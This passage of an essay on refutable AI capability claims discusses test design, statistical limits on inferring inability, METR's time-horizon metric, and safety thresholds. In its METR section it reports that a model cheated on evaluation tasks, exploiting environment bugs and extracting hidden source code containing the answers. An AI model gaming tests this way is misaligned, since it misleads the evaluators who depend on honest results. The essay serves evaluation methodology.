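| Query distribution | Pairs of positive whole numbers, with the length of each drawn evenly from 1 to 10 digits |
| Background conditions and elicitation effort | The best of ten prompts, chosen on separate sums; the most probable token every time; no fine-tuning |
| Success condition | The reply contains the exact sum and no other number |
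| Metric | The share of 1,000 new sums that the model gets right in one attempt |
| Threshold | 95% |
| Rival explanations | The model memorised the sums or copied the answer from the prompt |
| A further prediction | It also gets at least 90% of two-item shopping bills right |

"This model can add" then becomes "With this prompt and no tools, this version gives the exact sum of two positive whole numbers of up to ten digits at least 95% of the time, when every length is equally likely."

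The tester can now say in advance which results would count against the claim. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the model would get 935 or fewer of the 1,000 sums right only about one time in fifty, so a score that low would be strong evidence against the claim. A score of 965 or more would be about as rare, so it would be strong evidence in favour. If the score falls between these, the tester needs more sums to decide.

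The query distribution makes memorisation unlikely, because both numbers have one or two digits in only 4% of the pairs, and there are far too many other pairs to store. The tester can rule out copying by checking that the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

Settling all this beforehand stops a developer from narrowing the claim afterwards to sums the model got right. The further prediction helps expose a claim that was too narrow from the start. If the model passes the plain sums but fails the shopping bills, the narrow claim is still true. But the failure counts against calling the capability "addition", unless separate tests show that the model misread the bills.

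The full version of the claim is too long for a headline. A developer can write "it can add" in the announcement and list the eight items in the technical report, so that people who doubt the claim know what to test.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

A single verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but failures can have many causes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case from sociology. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 statistical models to a competition to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than outcomes that nobody can predict. The surveys recorded 12,942 features, which is a lot to learn from so few families,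 and they also left out relevant information. One child had better grades than predicted, apparently because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions will probably be poor with the data usually available.

Even when the test itself is sound, a run of failures leaves some success rates open. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 0.05:

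p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

At a success rate of 3%, someone who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In every row, n failures cannot rule out a success rate at which n more attempts would probably produce at least one success. So if a tester fails 100 times, that doesn't show that an attacker would probably fail too, if the attacker will make 100 attempts and can recognise the one that works.

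The formula also requires independent attempts, and repeated attempts at the same problem tend to have the same outcome. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model attempts ten problems ten times each and fails every time. If all attempts at a given problem have the same outcome, the 100 failures count as only ten independent ones, which can't rule out a success rate as high as 26%.

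Scoring that misses successes also raises the upper limit on the true success rate. If the scoring software detects only half of the genuine successes, 100 recorded failures in 100 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%.

The limit applies only to the kinds of query and elicitation methods tested. A better prompt might raise the success rate from 0.1% to 40%, and no number of attempts with the old prompt would reveal this. Testers can check their elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden capabilities, such as the models Hofstätter and colleagues built.

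A refutable claim that a model lacks a capability might read, "With the best of these 20 prompts, this harness and up to 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the model writes a working exploit for fewer than 1% of flaws of this kind." Supporting this claim at 95% confidence would require the model to fail on all of about 300 different flaws. If it succeeded on one, rates up to about 1.6% would remain plausible, so the test would no longer support the claim but would not clearly refute it. A single success would, however, refute the claim that the model cannot write such exploits at all.

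### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known capability measurements, specifies most of the items on the checklist. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed at a given rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks in its test suite that take a human expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

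The current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It normally runs each model six times on every task and then fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

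log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, α reflects how capable the model is, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.5. The curve gives it a 73% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 35 minutes. If β were larger, the chance of success would fall faster with task length, and the two horizons would be closer together.

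The choice of level can affect how much progress there seems to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

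Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon is only 6% longer. The 50% level may matter more to someone who can check the work and discard failures, but handing over work without checking it requires at least the 80% level. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

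The estimates also depend on the tasks and the analysis. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR expects such choices to matter more as models approach the limit of the suite, and it already calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

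The success condition made a much bigger difference in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
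|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The rows score the same model outputs but measure different things. The score measures how often the model completes a task within the rules if cheating counts as failure, and how often it passes by any means if cheating counts as success. When cheating counts as failure, a model that could have done the work honestly but cheated gets no credit.

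Discarding the attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's proposal to measure success only when the model was trying. But it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

A claim about GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon has to include the rule on cheating. It should also include the instructions given to the model, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

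### Whether human time is the right yardstick

Nguyen and Fithian list five things to check before treating a time horizon as a measure of capability:

- whether the tasks are representative of the real work people care about
- whether one number for each model and one for each task are enough to predict success
- whether human time means the same thing for every task, and whether testers measure it well
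- whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI
- whether equal increases in the horizon mean equal increases in capability

They test only the last two and assume the others hold. Using METR's data on 26 models, they replace the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and find that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. But the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

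The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era, and for the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the curve could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the suite, in which case extending the trend would be misleading.

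Their data also suggests that two numbers may not be enough. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. They did 83% of the time, so tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and some models may suit some tasks better than others.

Measuring tasks by human time has weaknesses too. METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The people it timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

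The logistic curve is only one way to summarise such data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared the results with those from a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of a model's performance on one benchmark, not as a fixed property of the model.

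The most serious doubts are about whether the tasks are representative. METR designs tasks with clear instructions that software can score, and it reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. According to him, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. This is good evidence against using the chart to predict how AI will perform on real work, but it doesn't show that METR measured performance on its own tasks wrongly.

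METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, addresses part of this problem. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Success on this task is judged by people, which is harder for others to reproduce than an automatic score but much closer to what a research organisation needs.

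### Safety thresholds as capability claims

AI developers set capability thresholds in their safety policies and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Saying that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold is a capability claim. Deciding what the developer should do in response is a separate step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. In September, it designated Astra as Critical. In the system card describing Claude Opus 5.5's tests and risks, Anthropic said that the model had reached one weapons threshold but not the next. Different evidence would refute each of these statements.

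| Statement | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Tests thorough enough to rule it out |
| Astra is Critical | Proof that its successes came from leaked answers, faulty tests or human help |
| Claude Opus 5.5 has reached one weapons threshold | The same kind of proof |
| It has not reached the next one | A verified success at that level, perhaps with better elicitation |

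"Cannot rule out" is the easiest of these claims to defend because it describes the evidence, not the model. A weak test supports it just as well as a strong one, so a developer who makes this claim should also report which tests it ran and what result would have ruled the capability out.

The same statement can still be a good reason to act. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Safeguards are then worth adding if the model has more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being dangerous. A developer can therefore reasonably treat a model as Critical long before having good evidence that it is.

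In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concludes that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The model's time horizon could not support this conclusion, because one scoring method put it above 270 hours. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

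A verified case of the model carrying out a long research project without help would have been strong evidence against that conclusion. The argument from the trend is the weakest support for it, because a threshold is meant to catch a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

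A dispute about Anthropic shows how much a threshold can depend on the baseline and on what counts as the system. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

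The capability here belongs to a company that uses AI, since Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. Someone could accept METR's figures and still deny that any model can speed up research this much by itself. The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's comparable figure rose to 1.9 when it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

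METR lists several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

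Outsiders can't check most of these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. But they can check whether Anthropic keeps up the pace that METR estimated. If it does, its models should improve about as much on the same index in the next year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate.
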